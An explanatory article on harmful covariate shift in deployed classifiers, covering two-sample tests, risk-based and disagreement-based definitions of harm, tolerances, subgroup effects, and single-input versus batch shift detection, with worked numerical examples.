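# Harmful covariate shift: detecting when changed inputs have weakened a deployed model

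## Deployed models and covariate shift

Harmful covariate shift is a change in a deployed model's inputs that makes its predictions less accurate. The inputs of most deployed models eventually change, for example when a hospital's patients get older or a factory replaces its cameras, and many of these changes are harmless. The difficulty is identifying the harmful ones, often from a few dozen inputs and before anyone knows which predictions were wrong.

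The models discussed here are mostly classifiers, which assign an input, such as a photograph or a patient's record, to one of a fixed set of classes. Developers train a classifier on examples whose correct class (the label) they know, then validate it by measuring its error rate on labelled examples they kept out of training. That error rate reliably predicts the error rate in use only as long as the inputs in use resemble those in the validation set.

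Suppose a hospital trains a classifier on its past admissions to predict which inpatients will die within two weeks. The inputs include age, laboratory results and how the patient arrived, and the label is whether the patient died in that period. The model does well in validation, and a second hospital, whose patients are considerably older, adopts it. The second hospital cannot compute an error rate on the first day because each patient's outcome may take up to two weeks to learn. In other applications, some labels never arrive. A bank, for example, never learns whether an applicant it turned away would have repaid the loan.

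Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, built a real model of this kind from the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals, using 91 input features. They considered it impractical to wait for a visible decline in performance before updating such a model, because outcomes like death come too late. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, write that labels after deployment are "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". They also cite a review that found that only 9 percent of the AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

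### Source, deployment and risk

The base model, *f*, is the trained classifier whose reliability is in question. Its developers trained and validated it on inputs from the source distribution, P, which here is the first hospital's patients. In use, it receives inputs from the deployment distribution, Q, here the second hospital's patients. The risk of *f* on a distribution is its expected loss there, where the loss is a number that measures how bad each prediction is. If a wrong prediction has a loss of 1 and a right one has a loss of 0, the risk is the error rate.

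Covariate shift means that P and Q differ while the probability of each label given the input stays the same ("covariate" is the statistical term for an input variable). The second hospital admits more eighty-year-olds, but an eighty-year-old with a given set of results is as likely to die there as at the first.

Under concept shift, the probability of a label given the input changes. For example, after a better drug comes into use, patients with the same test results die less often than before.

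In label shift, the frequencies of the labels change, but the distribution of inputs within each label stays the same. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) gives the example of a pneumonia outbreak. Pneumonia patients are as likely to cough as before, but there are many more of them, so a cough becomes stronger evidence of pneumonia. The probability of the label given the input has therefore changed, so label shift is not a case of covariate shift.

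Real changes are seldom pure cases like these. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, point out that an epidemic can raise the prevalence of a disease while mutations and partly effective drugs alter its symptoms, which violates both the covariate-shift and label-shift assumptions. The difference between the two hospitals may also be mixed. If the older patients are frailer in ways that the records omit, patients with identical inputs face different risks of death at the two hospitals, and there is some concept shift as well as covariate shift, which can't be checked without labels.

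### Testing whether two samples differ

The second hospital does have inputs from the start, with a large sample from P that came with the model and a small but growing sample from Q. A two-sample test is a statistical procedure for deciding whether two samples come from the same distribution. Its null hypothesis, the assumption we keep unless the data contradict it, is here that P = Q.

*Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* (2020) sets out the procedure in four steps. The user first chooses a significance level, conventionally 5 percent, and then computes a test statistic, a number that tends to grow as the samples become less alike. For a single feature, the statistic might be the difference between the two averages. The third step is to compute the p-value, the probability of a statistic at least that large if the null hypothesis is true. If the p-value is below the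 significance level, the user rejects the null hypothesis and concludes that the distributions differ. A common way to estimate the p-value is to pool the two samples, split the pool at random into two groups of the original sizes, recompute the statistic, and repeat this many times. The p-value is roughly the share of splits that give a statistic at least as large as the original.

Such a test can go wrong in two ways, which *Compress Then Test* (2023) defines as Type I and Type II errors. A Type I error is a false alarm, in which the test rejects the null hypothesis although P = Q. A Type II error is a miss, in which the test fails to reject the null hypothesis although the distributions differ. The power of the test is the probability that it detects a difference when one exists. The user controls the false alarm rate directly by setting the significance level, but power depends on the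 size of the shift, the number of inputs and the choice of statistic. Failing to reject the null hypothesis is therefore weak evidence of stability unless the test had high power.

Power is usually low with small batches. Suppose 40 percent of the first hospital's patients are over 65, a proportion known exactly from its large set of records, and 60 percent of the second hospital's are. The test counts the over-65s in a batch of new patients and fires when there are too many. In a batch of ten, it can fire only at eight or more, because seven or more would occur by chance in 5.5 percent of unshifted batches, slightly above the permitted rate. At the second hospital, only 17 percent of batches of ten contain eight or more over-65s. With fifty patients, the threshold is 27 and the power rises to 84 percent.

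Even this result overstates the test's power in practice, because it assumes that the monitor tests only age. A monitor that runs a separate test on each of 91 features, the number in the Toronto model, has 91 chances of a false alarm. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests, which leaves about 0.055 percent for each. With ten patients, the age test then raises an alarm only if all ten are over 65, which happens in 0.6 percent of batches at the second hospital.

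Experiments on images support this. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) simulated many shifts, including noise, rotations and missing classes, on two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs), and applied various tests at the 5 percent significance level. The best method overall compares a classifier's output class probabilities on the two samples. It detected 19 percent of the shifts with ten images, 47 percent with fifty and 79 percent with ten thousand.

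Some of the shifts that existing tests miss substantially reduce a model's accuracy. In *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022) tried several tests on CIFAR-10.1, a later collection of photographs that closely resembles CIFAR-10. Their base model's accuracy was 87 percent on CIFAR-10 but 77 percent on CIFAR-10.1. Given fifty images, the method that Rabanser and colleagues had found best detected the shift in 12 percent of runs. Another test, which trains a second classifier to tell the original and new samples apart, signaled a shift in 4 percent of runs, about as often as it would on unshifted data.

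### Changes that do no damage

With large samples, the opposite problem arises, and tests can flag shifts that are harmless. MNIST comes with an official division into training and test images, which users generally treat as random. Rabanser and colleagues found that their tests flagged it as shifted. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right than those in the test set, and a direct comparison of the two groups gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰. The difference is real but, by their own check, harmless. The tests can flag such a shift because their null hypothesis, P = Q, does not involve the base model.

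The link between a change in the inputs and a change in the error rate is easy to write down. Let e(x) be the probability that *f* is wrong on input x. Under covariate shift e(x) is the same at both hospitals, because neither the model nor the probability of each label given x has changed. The error rate on P is the average of e(x) with the inputs weighted as they occur in P, and likewise for Q. Subtracting one from the other gives

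risk on Q − risk on P = Σₓ [Q(x) − P(x)] · e(x),

where the sum runs over all possible inputs. The risk rises only if the inputs move, on balance, towards places where the model errs more often. Say the hospital model is wrong on 5 percent of patients up to 65 and 15 percent of patients over 65, and that the mix within each age group stays the same. Going from 40 to 60 percent over-65s then raises the error rate from 9 to 11 percent. Had the model been equally accurate in both groups, the same shift would have cost nothing. Had it been better on the old, the shift would have helped.

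Inputs can change a great deal without doing much harm to a model's accuracy. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) examines four tabular datasets, including one on the readmission of diabetes patients and one on credit default, in which standard shift detectors separated old inputs from new with an AUROC of at least 0.9, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The loss of accuracy still stayed below 4.84 percentage points, the paper's threshold for harm. The paper's explanation, which matches the formula, is that accuracy depends on how much of the data falls in the mistake region, the set of inputs on which the base model is wrong. Changes that leave this share the same don't affect accuracy. A hospital might well object to a loss of four points, however, so whether a change counts as harmless depends on the threshold chosen.

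A model can perform well on kinds of input that were absent from its training data, as Ginsberg and colleagues showed with rotated digits. They trained LeNet-5, a small neural network for images, on MNIST digits turned counterclockwise by 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80 degrees, then tested it at every fifth degree from −25 to 125. Accuracy was nearly identical at all nineteen test angles from −5 to 85 degrees, although fourteen of them were absent from the training data. A two-sample test with enough images would be correct to report a shift at, say, 30 degrees, but a user who withdrew the network for that reason would gain nothing.

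Ginsberg and colleagues define a model's generalization set as the range of distributions on which it keeps its performance. They concede that nobody can describe this set exactly, because it depends on the model, the data and the training algorithm together. The demonstration is also modest, since most of the new angles lie between two that the network had seen, and accuracy held for only five degrees beyond either end of the training range. Rabanser and colleagues report a stronger example from COIL-100, a set of photographs of 100 objects on a turntable. Their source images showed the objects from 0 to 175 degrees, and the target images showed them from 180 to 355. The tests detected the shift, but the classifier's accuracy did not fall.

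Covariate shift can also severely harm a model in a simple setting. Podkopaev and Ramdas place half of their data points in a cluster around the origin and the other half near a circle of radius 1, and a point's label depends only on its distance from the origin. In the source data, the outer points occupy only an arc on the right-hand side, from −60 to 60 degrees. A straight line separates this arc from the cluster quite well, so logistic regression, which fits such a line, performs well in validation. In deployment, the outer points spread around the whole circle. The labelling rule has not changed, but most of the circle now lies on the wrong side of the line, because the model learned a rule that matched the true one only where there were source data.

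Whether a shift is harmful therefore depends on both the shift and the model, and can even depend on which way the model is moved between sites. Subasri and colleagues found that models in Toronto kept their performance when moved from academic to community hospitals, but not when moved the other way. For patients aged 65 or older, moving a model from community to academic hospitals lowered its AUROC (a measure of how well it ranks patients by risk) by 0.05.

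### Origin of the term

Statisticians had studied covariate shift for years, mainly to correct for it, before researchers began to ask routinely whether a detected shift mattered. Rabanser and colleagues made this one of their stated goals. They distinguished "malignant" shifts from benign ones, which are real changes that barely affect performance. As a rough check, they proposed getting true labels for the few new inputs that look least like the source data and testing the model on them.

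In work first circulated in 2021, Podkopaev and Ramdas argued that an alarm should depend on whether a shift is harmful or benign, and that whether it is a covariate shift or a label shift is secondary. They call a shift harmful if it raises the risk by more than an amount the user set in advance. An appendix to their paper is already titled "Testing for harmful covariate shift", and the arc and the circle come from that appendix.

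Their method needs at least some true labels from deployment. Ginsberg and colleagues, in a paper at the 2023 ICLR machine-learning conference, wanted to do without them. They defined harmful covariate shift as "a change in distribution that may weaken the generalization of a predictive model". The word "may" is important because, without labels, they could not compare error rates to confirm that a model had weakened. Their formal definition instead depends on whether models that all do well on P disagree with one another more often on Q. They built a test called the Detectron on this idea.

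Recent papers still use "harmful" in both senses. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) follows Podkopaev and Ramdas in calling a shift harmful when it raises risk excessively. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) uses the Detectron and flags a shift as harmful when disagreement on the new inputs significantly exceeds the rate expected on source data.

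## Deciding what counts as harm

As the two-hospital example showed, covariate shift changes a model's error rate only when inputs move between regions where the model errs often and regions where it seldom errs. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 23 percent of the inputs in a small group, A, and on 3 percent of those in a large group, B. In the source data, A makes up 10 percent of the inputs and B makes up 90 percent, so the overall error rate is 0.10 × 23 + 0.90 × 3 = 5 percent. If A grows to 40 percent in deployment, and the mix within each group stays the same, the error rate rises to 11 percent. If A shrinks to 2 percent, the error rate falls to 3.4 percent.

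Each percentage point of the inputs that moves from group B to group A adds 0.2 points to the overall error rate, because the two groups' error rates are 20 points apart. A shift within B doesn't change the overall error rate as long as the model still errs on 3 percent of B, even if a two-sample test detects the shift.

### The mistake region

A lemma in *When to Trust a PFN* puts this in a more general form. Let r(x, y) be the probability of meeting input x with label y in deployment, divided by the probability of meeting the same pair at the source. Let ℓ be 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. Then

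risk on Q − risk on P = E_P[(r − 1) · ℓ],

where E_P is the average over the source distribution. The proof is short. Weighting each source example by r turns an average over P into an average over Q, so the risk on Q is E_P[r · ℓ], and subtracting the risk on P, which is E_P[ℓ], gives the formula. When A grows from 10 to 40 percent, r is 4 in A and 2/3 in B. Group A contributes 0.10 × 0.23 × 3, or 6.9 points, and B contributes 0.90 × 0.03 × (−1/3), or −0.9 points. The total is the rise of 6 points calculated above.

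Since ℓ is 0 wherever the prediction is right, only the mistake region contributes, so the change in the error rate is the probability of that region under Q minus its probability under P. The lemma treats the region as a set of pairs of inputs and labels, so it also covers concept shift. It requires every pair that occurs in deployment to have had some probability at the source, because computing r would otherwise mean dividing by zero. The circle example of Podkopaev and Ramdas doesn't meet this condition, because their source data contain no outer points on the left, but subtracting the probabilities still works there.

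A common measure of the size of a shift is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities of any one set under P and Q. The mistake region is one such set, so the error rate cannot change by more than this distance. The paper states a correct but looser limit, twice as high. When A grows from 10 to 40 percent, the distance is 30 points and the error rate rises by 6 points. The reverse shift has the same distance but lowers the error rate by 6 points.

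On real datasets, a shift can raise or lower accuracy. In *When to Trust a PFN*, accuracy rose by 9.4 points under the shift on Adult Income, where the model predicts whether a person has a high income. This was apparently because the new data came from women, fewer of whom had high incomes in that dataset, so predictions of low income were right more often. On Covertype, where the model predicts forest type and the shift is in elevation, accuracy fell by 83.5 points.

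### Risk above a tolerance

The most direct criterion of harm compares the base model's risk at the source with its risk in deployment. Podkopaev and Ramdas give an absolute and a relative version, each with a tolerance ε that the user sets in advance, and also allow for a fixed limit c. A shift is harmful if

- risk on Q > risk on P + ε (absolute),
- risk on Q > (1 + ε) · risk on P (relative), or
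- risk on Q > c (fixed limit), for example when accuracy drops below 80 percent.

Every other shift is benign. Under the absolute and relative versions, that includes any shift that lowers the risk. The choice of version affects which shifts count as harmful. Suppose the source error rate is 5 percent, as before, and compare an absolute tolerance of 5 points, a relative tolerance of 30 percent and a minimum accuracy of 80 percent. If A grows to 20 percent of the inputs, the error rate is 7 percent and the shift is harmful only under the relative rule. At 40 percent, it is also harmful under the absolute rule. Accuracy falls below 80 percent only when A makes up more than 85 percent of the inputs.

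A relative tolerance suits models that rarely make mistakes. If a screening model's error rate rises from 0.1 to 0.4 percent, it has quadrupled but is still within an absolute tolerance of one percentage point. A fixed limit makes sense where a contract or regulation sets a minimum accuracy, but because it does not depend on the source risk, a model that was never good enough will exceed it without any shift.

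These formulas assume a single distribution Q, but the inputs may keep drifting. Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore replace the risk on Q with the running risk, the average of the expected losses on all inputs so far. The shift is harmful if the running risk ever exceeds the source risk by more than the tolerance. The running risk is convenient for tests that repeat after every new label, but it reacts slowly. Suppose a model errs on 5 percent of its first 900 patients and on 25 percent of those who follow. The running risk reaches 10 percent only after another 300 patients, and the model gets about 75 of them wrong. The running risk measures average performance since deployment, but deciding whether to use the model on tomorrow's patients requires an average over recent patients.

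Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, use a stricter definition, which they call post-deployment deterioration. Let g be the rule that gives the true labels at the source and g′ the rule in deployment. Deterioration has occurred when

err(f; Q, g′) > err(f; P, g),

where err(f; Q, g′) is the error rate of *f* on inputs from Q with labels from g′. This is the absolute criterion with a tolerance of zero. It allows for concept shift, since g and g′ may differ, but it treats the label as a fixed function of the input, so two patients with identical records cannot have different outcomes. Few real shifts leave an error rate exactly where it was. Without a tolerance, then, nearly every shift that does not help the model is harmful, even if it adds only a hundredth of a point.

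### Outlier scores

Labels from deployment are often missing, so some definitions of harm replace errors with a quantity computed from the inputs. In *Test for non-negligible adverse shifts*, Kamulete (2022) gives each input an outlier score, with higher scores for more worrying inputs. The null hypothesis is that the new sample is not substantively worse than the old one, rather than that P = Q. Medical researchers use a similar hypothesis in noninferiority trials, which check that a new treatment is not appreciably worse than an existing one.

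The statistic, T, is based on the probability that a random new input scores higher than a random old one. It gives extra weight to the highest scores, so changes among ordinary inputs have little effect on it. A shift is adverse if T is higher than it would be with both samples drawn from P. If scores are high in group A and low in group B, growth in A is adverse and a decline in A is not, which agrees with the risk criterion.

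The user chooses the score, which may be a proxy for predictive performance, and the criterion is only as good as that choice. In the circle example, suppose the score is the model's own uncertainty. Logistic regression is least certain near its dividing line. The new outer points on the left are further from the line than the central cluster is, so the model misclassifies them with great confidence, and by this score they are the least worrying inputs. A score based on distance from the source data would be high for these points, but also for photographs of familiar objects from new angles, on which a classifier can keep its accuracy, as the turntable experiment showed. For this reason, Podkopaev and Ramdas contrast their approach with Kamulete's. They measure how harmful a shift is by the drop in accuracy, or by the rise in some other loss that the user specifies.

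### Disagreement among good models

Ginsberg and colleagues also wanted a definition that required no deployment labels, but they wanted it to depend on what models learn from the source data. They start from the generalization set, R. Developers shape part of R deliberately. For example, they build convolutional networks to tolerate changes in an object's position in the image, and they train models on altered copies of the data to teach them to ignore the alterations. If several models have the same R but disagree on inputs from Q, at least one of them must be wrong there, so Q lies outside R.

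Because nobody can write R down, the formal definition uses a limit on source loss in its place. Let F be a class of models, such as all networks with a certain architecture, and let α be the highest acceptable loss on P. A covariate shift is (ℓ, α, F)-harmful if F contains two or more models such that

- each has a loss of at most α on P, and
- the probability that some two of them disagree about an input is higher under Q than under P.

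The first inequality in the paper's printed formula is reversed, so it requires a loss greater than α. This must be a mistake, because the accompanying text requires good models, and two bad models would satisfy the printed version. The definition concerns the class F as a whole and does not refer to the base model. It also sets no tolerance, so any increase in disagreement is enough.

Ginsberg and colleagues relate their definition to an older measure of how far apart two distributions are, the A-distance, where A stands for a chosen collection of sets and has nothing to do with group A. It is

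d(P, Q) = 2 · max |P(S) − Q(S)|,

where the maximum runs over the sets S in the collection. With every possible set in the collection, the A-distance is twice the total variation distance. If the sets are those that models in F can mark out, it equals 2(1 − 2e), where e is the lowest error rate that any model in F can achieve in telling source inputs from deployment inputs. When group A grows to 40 percent, the best strategy is to guess "deployment" for every input in A and "source" for every input in B. This is wrong for 10 percent of source inputs and 60 percent of deployment inputs, so e is 35 percent and the distance is 0.6.

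The A-distance is large whenever a model in F can distinguish the two kinds of input. Ginsberg and colleagues count only differences on which good models disagree. If every good model classifies digits correctly at any angle, a shift to rotated digits is harmless by their definition, even though a classifier could easily separate rotated digits from upright ones.

That conclusion depends on the word "every". A flexible network can probably learn to misclassify digits at 30 degrees while classifying those at the source angles correctly, and if F contains one such network, the shift to 30 degrees is harmful under the formal definition. This definition is broader than the idea behind it because R depends on the training algorithm, which the definition does not include. In practice, Ginsberg and colleagues narrow the gap by training the disagreeing models with the same algorithm and data augmentation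 as the base model.

Nguyen and colleagues have a disagreement criterion too, and theirs includes the base model. A shift is deteriorating in this sense if the class contains a model h for which

- the source error rates of h and *f* are both at most ε_f, and
- h disagrees with *f* more often on Q than on P.

In the analysis, ε_f is the error rate of *f* on source data, so *h* must be at least as accurate as *f* on that data.

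They also offer a lemma that this criterion and a real rise in error are equivalent under certain conditions. Half of the lemma holds, namely that a rise in error implies the criterion is met. If there is no concept shift, the true labelling rule g belongs to the class, and the error rate of *f* has risen, then g can serve as h, because it makes no mistakes and disagrees with *f* exactly where *f* is wrong.

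For the other half, the lemma requires disagreement to rise by at least 2(κ + ε), where κ is an upper limit on the total variation distance and ε is the source error rate of *f*. No shift can meet this condition. Disagreement is the probability of the set of inputs on which h and *f* differ, and no set's probability can change by more than the total variation distance, so disagreement can rise by at most κ. The lemma therefore doesn't establish that more disagreement means more error, and simple counterexamples show that it need not.

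### Where disagreement and error diverge

A shift can count as deteriorating even when the error rate of *f* falls. In the example of groups A and B, suppose that there are two classes and that the model class contains every labelling rule. Suppose also that h corrects all the mistakes *f* makes in B, which affect 2.7 percent of source inputs, and makes equally many new ones elsewhere in B. Then h has the same 5 percent error rate as *f*, and the two disagree on 5.4 percent of source inputs. If A then shrinks from 10 to 2 percent of inputs, B grows from 90 to 98 percent and disagreement rises to 5.9 percent. The shift therefore counts as deteriorating, although the error rate of *f* falls from 5 to 3.4 percent.

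The monitoring algorithm that Nguyen and colleagues propose depends on a narrower condition, that the largest disagreement with *f* any good model can reach is higher on Q than on P. On P, this maximum is 10 percent, reached by a model that corrects all of *f*'s mistakes and makes as many new ones. When A shrinks, the maximum falls to 8.8 percent, and the algorithm would rightly raise no alarm. But suppose that B consists of two halves, each with a 3 percent error rate, and that one grows from 45 to 60 percent of the inputs while the other shrinks to 30 percent. The maximum rises to 11.7 percent, although *f*'s overall error rate is unchanged.

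These examples assume a completely flexible class, and the result changes with the complexity of the models. Nguyen and colleagues express this as

ξ = TV − 2η.

Here ξ is the largest rise in disagreement with *f* that any good model shows, and TV is the total variation distance. The term η is how far the best good model falls short of an ideal classifier at agreeing with *f* on source inputs while contradicting it on deployment inputs. In a rich class η is small, so ξ is positive for most shifts and largely reflects their size. When A grows to 40 percent, a completely flexible class gives a ξ of 21 points, although the error rate rises by only 6 points. In a simple class η can be so large that ξ is zero.

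Ginsberg and colleagues illustrate the effect with points in a plane whose true labels depend on which side of a quadratic curve they fall. They consider one shift to points near the training data and another to points further away. If F contains only straight lines, both shifts are harmless, because all lines that fit the training data give the same answers on the new points. If F also contains quadratic curves, the far shift becomes harmful, because curves that fit the training data disagree about the far points. The near shift becomes harmful only if F includes polynomials of degree three or higher, which can fit the training data and still disagree about the near points.

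Judging the far group by disagreement can give a different result from judging it by error rate. Suppose *f* is the true quadratic curve. It makes no mistakes on the far points, so the shift is benign by the risk criterion, but other quadratics fit the training data just as well and disagree with *f* there. If F contains only straight lines, all those that fit the training data well may give the same wrong answer on the far points, raising the error rate without raising disagreement.

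Ginsberg and colleagues accept as an unavoidable limitation that their method can miss harmful shifts when the model class is simple. They add that a model too simple for its task will often do poorly even on held-out source data, so nobody is likely to deploy it. In the circle example, though, logistic regression does well on the source arc, so a developer would have no reason to reject it. The lines that fit the source data vary slightly in tilt and may disagree about new points near the top and bottom of the circle, but they all misclassify the points on the far left.

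There is still a good case for the disagreement criterion when *f* turns out to be right. Before labels arrive, the user of the quadratic model cannot know that it is the true curve and that other models that fit the source data equally well are wrong. Rising disagreement means that the source data no longer determine the right prediction, and a hospital may reasonably want to know this even if its model's predictions turn out to be correct. But calling such a shift "harmful" is misleading if readers take the word to mean that accuracy has dropped.

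The same shift can also weaken one model more than another. Ginsberg and colleagues trained two models to diagnose heart disease using data from patients in Cleveland and Hungary, then tested them on patients from Switzerland and Long Beach. The AUROC of a set of boosted decision trees fell from 0.88 to 0.70, while that of a small neural network fell from 0.85 to 0.42, which is worse than guessing.

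### Setting the tolerance and choosing the loss

The right tolerance depends on how much harm mistakes do and what the user would do without the model, and the supplier of a monitoring tool knows neither. In a hospital, the clinicians who act on the predictions and the committee responsible for the model should set it. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that data stewards or governance committees periodically review the alerts. Those reviewers should agree before deployment on the tolerance beyond which they would act, since anyone who picks it after seeing the results can make almost any shift count as harmless.

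One way to set the tolerance is to compare the model with its replacement. If doctors working without the model would misjudge 9 percent of the new patients, a model with a source error rate of 5 percent is worth keeping until its error rate has risen by 4 percentage points. The committee may prefer a lower tolerance, because a review takes time and the model may get worse in the meantime. But staff who receive many false alarms stop paying attention to them.

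A limit chosen for statistical convenience is a poor substitute for this kind of judgement. *When to Trust a PFN* takes its limit of 4.84 points from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far a sample average is likely to stray from the true one. With 1,280 examples and a 5 percent chance of error, the limit is √(ln 20 / 1280), or 0.0484. With four times as many examples, it would be 2.4 points. Four of the paper's seven benign datasets, on which models lost 2.8 to 4.5 points of accuracy, would then count as harmful, even though the models and the shifts were the same. The limit is reasonable for a benchmark, where researchers want to label a shift harmful only if the loss of accuracy stands out from noise, but a hospital can't use it to decide how many extra mistakes to accept.

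The user must also decide which loss to watch, and the error rate can be a bad choice when some mistakes are worse than others. Suppose a mortality model misses a death in 2 percent of patients and raises a false alarm in 8 percent. After a shift, it misses a death in 4 percent and raises a false alarm in 5 percent. The error rate has fallen from 10 to 9 percent, but if a missed death has a loss of 1 and a false alarm a loss of 0.1, the risk has risen from 0.028 to 0.045, an increase of about 60 percent. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened, may be a better choice for a model whose users rely on its stated probabilities.

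Podkopaev and Ramdas require only that the loss have an upper limit. The logarithmic loss has none, because the loss from a confident mistake can be arbitrarily large. Very rare mistakes could then account for most of the true risk without appearing in the sample, so the sample average would give no reliable bound on that risk. In regression, squared error is acceptable if the outcomes have natural limits, as rainfall does, but may not be for financial losses. AUROC, which medical studies often report, fits the scheme less easily. It measures how the model ranks pairs of patients rather than averaging losses on single inputs, so the formula for the mistake region does not apply to it.

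### Harm that an average hides

Even a well-chosen loss can hide serious harm if the user looks only at the average. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) points out that performance rarely changes uniformly and may fall sharply for some subgroups while barely falling for others. Suppose dialysis patients make up 5 percent of admissions at the new hospital and are much sicker than those at the old one. The model's error rate for them rises from 5 to 25 percent, while for everyone else it falls from 5 to 4.5 percent. The overall error rate rises only to 5.5 percent, which is within all the tolerances considered above.

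The remedy is to apply the risk criterion within each group G that matters:

risk on Q within G > risk on P within G + ε_G.

The tolerance ε_G can differ between groups, for example when mistakes are more dangerous for some patients than for others. The user has to name the groups in advance. Small groups provide little evidence; a thousand labelled admissions, for example, include only about fifty dialysis patients. Testing many groups at once also brings back the problem of multiple false alarms. If there is enough evidence to tell which group has been harmed, developers can correct the model for that group and leave it unchanged for the others.

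Checking each group separately can miss a rise in total errors. If group A grows from 10 to 40 percent of the inputs while the error rate stays at 23 percent in A and 3 percent in B, a rule that checks only within each group finds no harm. The model is as reliable as before for any given patient, but the hospital now sees more than twice as many errors per hundred patients. A user who cares about both the error rate in each group and the total number of errors needs a separate tolerance for the total.

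## Judging a batch of inputs instead of single inputs

A hospital that uses a mortality model has to decide whether a single patient's record is so unusual that doctors should disregard the prediction. It also has to decide whether the model's error rate in validation still holds for the patients now arriving.

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection helps decide whether to use the model's prediction for a single input. A detector scores how much each input differs from the training data. If the score passes a threshold, the system abstains, meaning that it withholds the prediction and refers the case to a person. A batch test compares a group of recent inputs with source data to help decide whether to investigate the model. An alarm is a reason to do so, regardless of which patients were in the batch.

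*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes OOD detection as a hypothesis test on a sample of one. The null hypothesis is that the input x came from P, and the user rejects it when a statistic φ(x) falls below a threshold k. This test can reject only if the input is improbable by itself, whereas a batch test can also respond to a pattern among ordinary inputs. If 40 percent of the first hospital's patients are over 65, one seventy-year-old is unremarkable, but ten patients in a batch of ten would all be over 65 by chance only about once in 10,000 batches.

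### How detectors score one input

The simplest score is the model's own confidence. Most neural classifiers end in a softmax layer, which produces a probability for each class, and the confidence is the largest of these. If a network gives three classes probabilities of 0.96, 0.03 and 0.01, its confidence is 0.96. The detector treats low confidence as a sign that the input is unlike the training data. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, note that this score is still competitive with more elaborate ones.

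A second kind of score measures distance. The detector takes the input's features, e(x), which are the numbers in the network's last layer before classification. For each class c, it has already computed the average features of the training examples, μ_c, and it uses a covariance matrix Σ to describe how features vary within classes. The Mahalanobis distance (squared) to the nearest class is

min over c of (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c).

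The matrix gives more weight to gaps in directions where the source features vary little. If two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5, a gap of 2 adds 1 to the total for the first feature and 16 for the second.

The third approach is to train a generative model on the source inputs, use it to estimate the probability density p(x) of each new input, and flag those with low density. For any of these scores, the user can set the threshold using source data, such as one that flags 5 percent of source inputs. Selective classification studies which inputs a classifier should abstain on.

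### A small shift and a single outlier

Suppose a detector gives higher scores to more unusual inputs, and its scores on source inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A threshold of 1.645 flags 5 percent of source inputs. If the mean rises to 0.5 in deployment and the standard deviation stays the same, the detector flags only about 13 percent of the shifted inputs. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 would catch half of them, but it would also flag 31 percent of source inputs.

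A test on the average score of 50 inputs does much better. The average of 50 source scores has a standard deviation of 1/√50, or 0.141, so the 5 percent threshold for the average is 1.645 × 0.141, or 0.233. After the shift, the average centres on 0.5, which is 1.9 standard deviations above this threshold, so the test detects the shift in 97 percent of batches. With batches of ten inputs, it detects the shift in 47 percent.

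Counting the flagged inputs is less effective. In a batch of 50, the alarm threshold must be at least six flagged inputs to keep the false-alarm rate on unshifted batches below 5 percent. After the shift, 62 percent of batches reach that threshold. The count discards information because scores of 1.6 and −1 affect it equally.

The advantage reverses when one input is extreme and the rest are normal. Suppose one input in a batch of 100 has a score of 6. A single-input detector flags it even with a threshold of 4, which an unshifted input exceeds about three times in 100,000. But the outlier raises the batch average by only 0.06, while the threshold for an average of 100 scores is 0.165. The test on the average flags about 15 percent of such batches, compared with 5 percent of normal batches.

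A batch test that used the highest score instead of the average would catch the outlier almost every time. But it would detect the half-point shift in only 24 percent of batches of 100, while the test on the average would almost always detect it. The choice of statistic therefore depends on whether the user expects many inputs to change slightly or a few to change a lot. None of these calculations involves the base model's errors, so the half-point shift may be harmless and the model may be right about the outlier.

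### General tests for a batch

Real inputs such as images have thousands of dimensions, so most batch tests first reduce each input to a few numbers. Black-box shift detection uses the base model for this, by comparing its softmax outputs on the two samples. For each class, it applies a Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test, whose statistic is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions:

Z = max over z of |F_P(z) − F_Q(z)|.

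Here F_P(z) is the share of source inputs with an output of at most z, and F_Q(z) is the same share for new inputs. If 30 percent of source images and 55 percent of new images get a probability of at most 0.1 for "cat", the gap at z = 0.1 is 25 percentage points. With ten classes there are ten tests, so under the Bonferroni correction an alarm at the 5 percent level requires a smallest p-value below 0.005.

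The method began as a test for label shift. If the model's confusion matrix (the table of how often it predicts each class for each true class) is invertible, any label shift changes the distribution of the model's predictions. A covariate shift may leave that distribution unchanged, because many different inputs produce the same output. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that it is easy to construct shifts that leave the reduced data unchanged, but they expect these to be rare unless an adversary designs them.

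Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all the dimensions at once. It uses a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are, such as exp(−‖x − x′‖²/σ), where σ sets the scale. The squared statistic is

average similarity within the source sample + average similarity within the new sample − 2 × average similarity between the samples.

If both samples come from the same distribution, new inputs resemble source inputs as much as they resemble one another, so the similarity terms in the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) cancel on average. The user gets a p-value by repeatedly shuffling the pooled samples. The test loses power as the number of dimensions grows, so users often reduce the dimensions first. Deep kernel MMD, a more recent version, uses a neural network to learn the similarity function.

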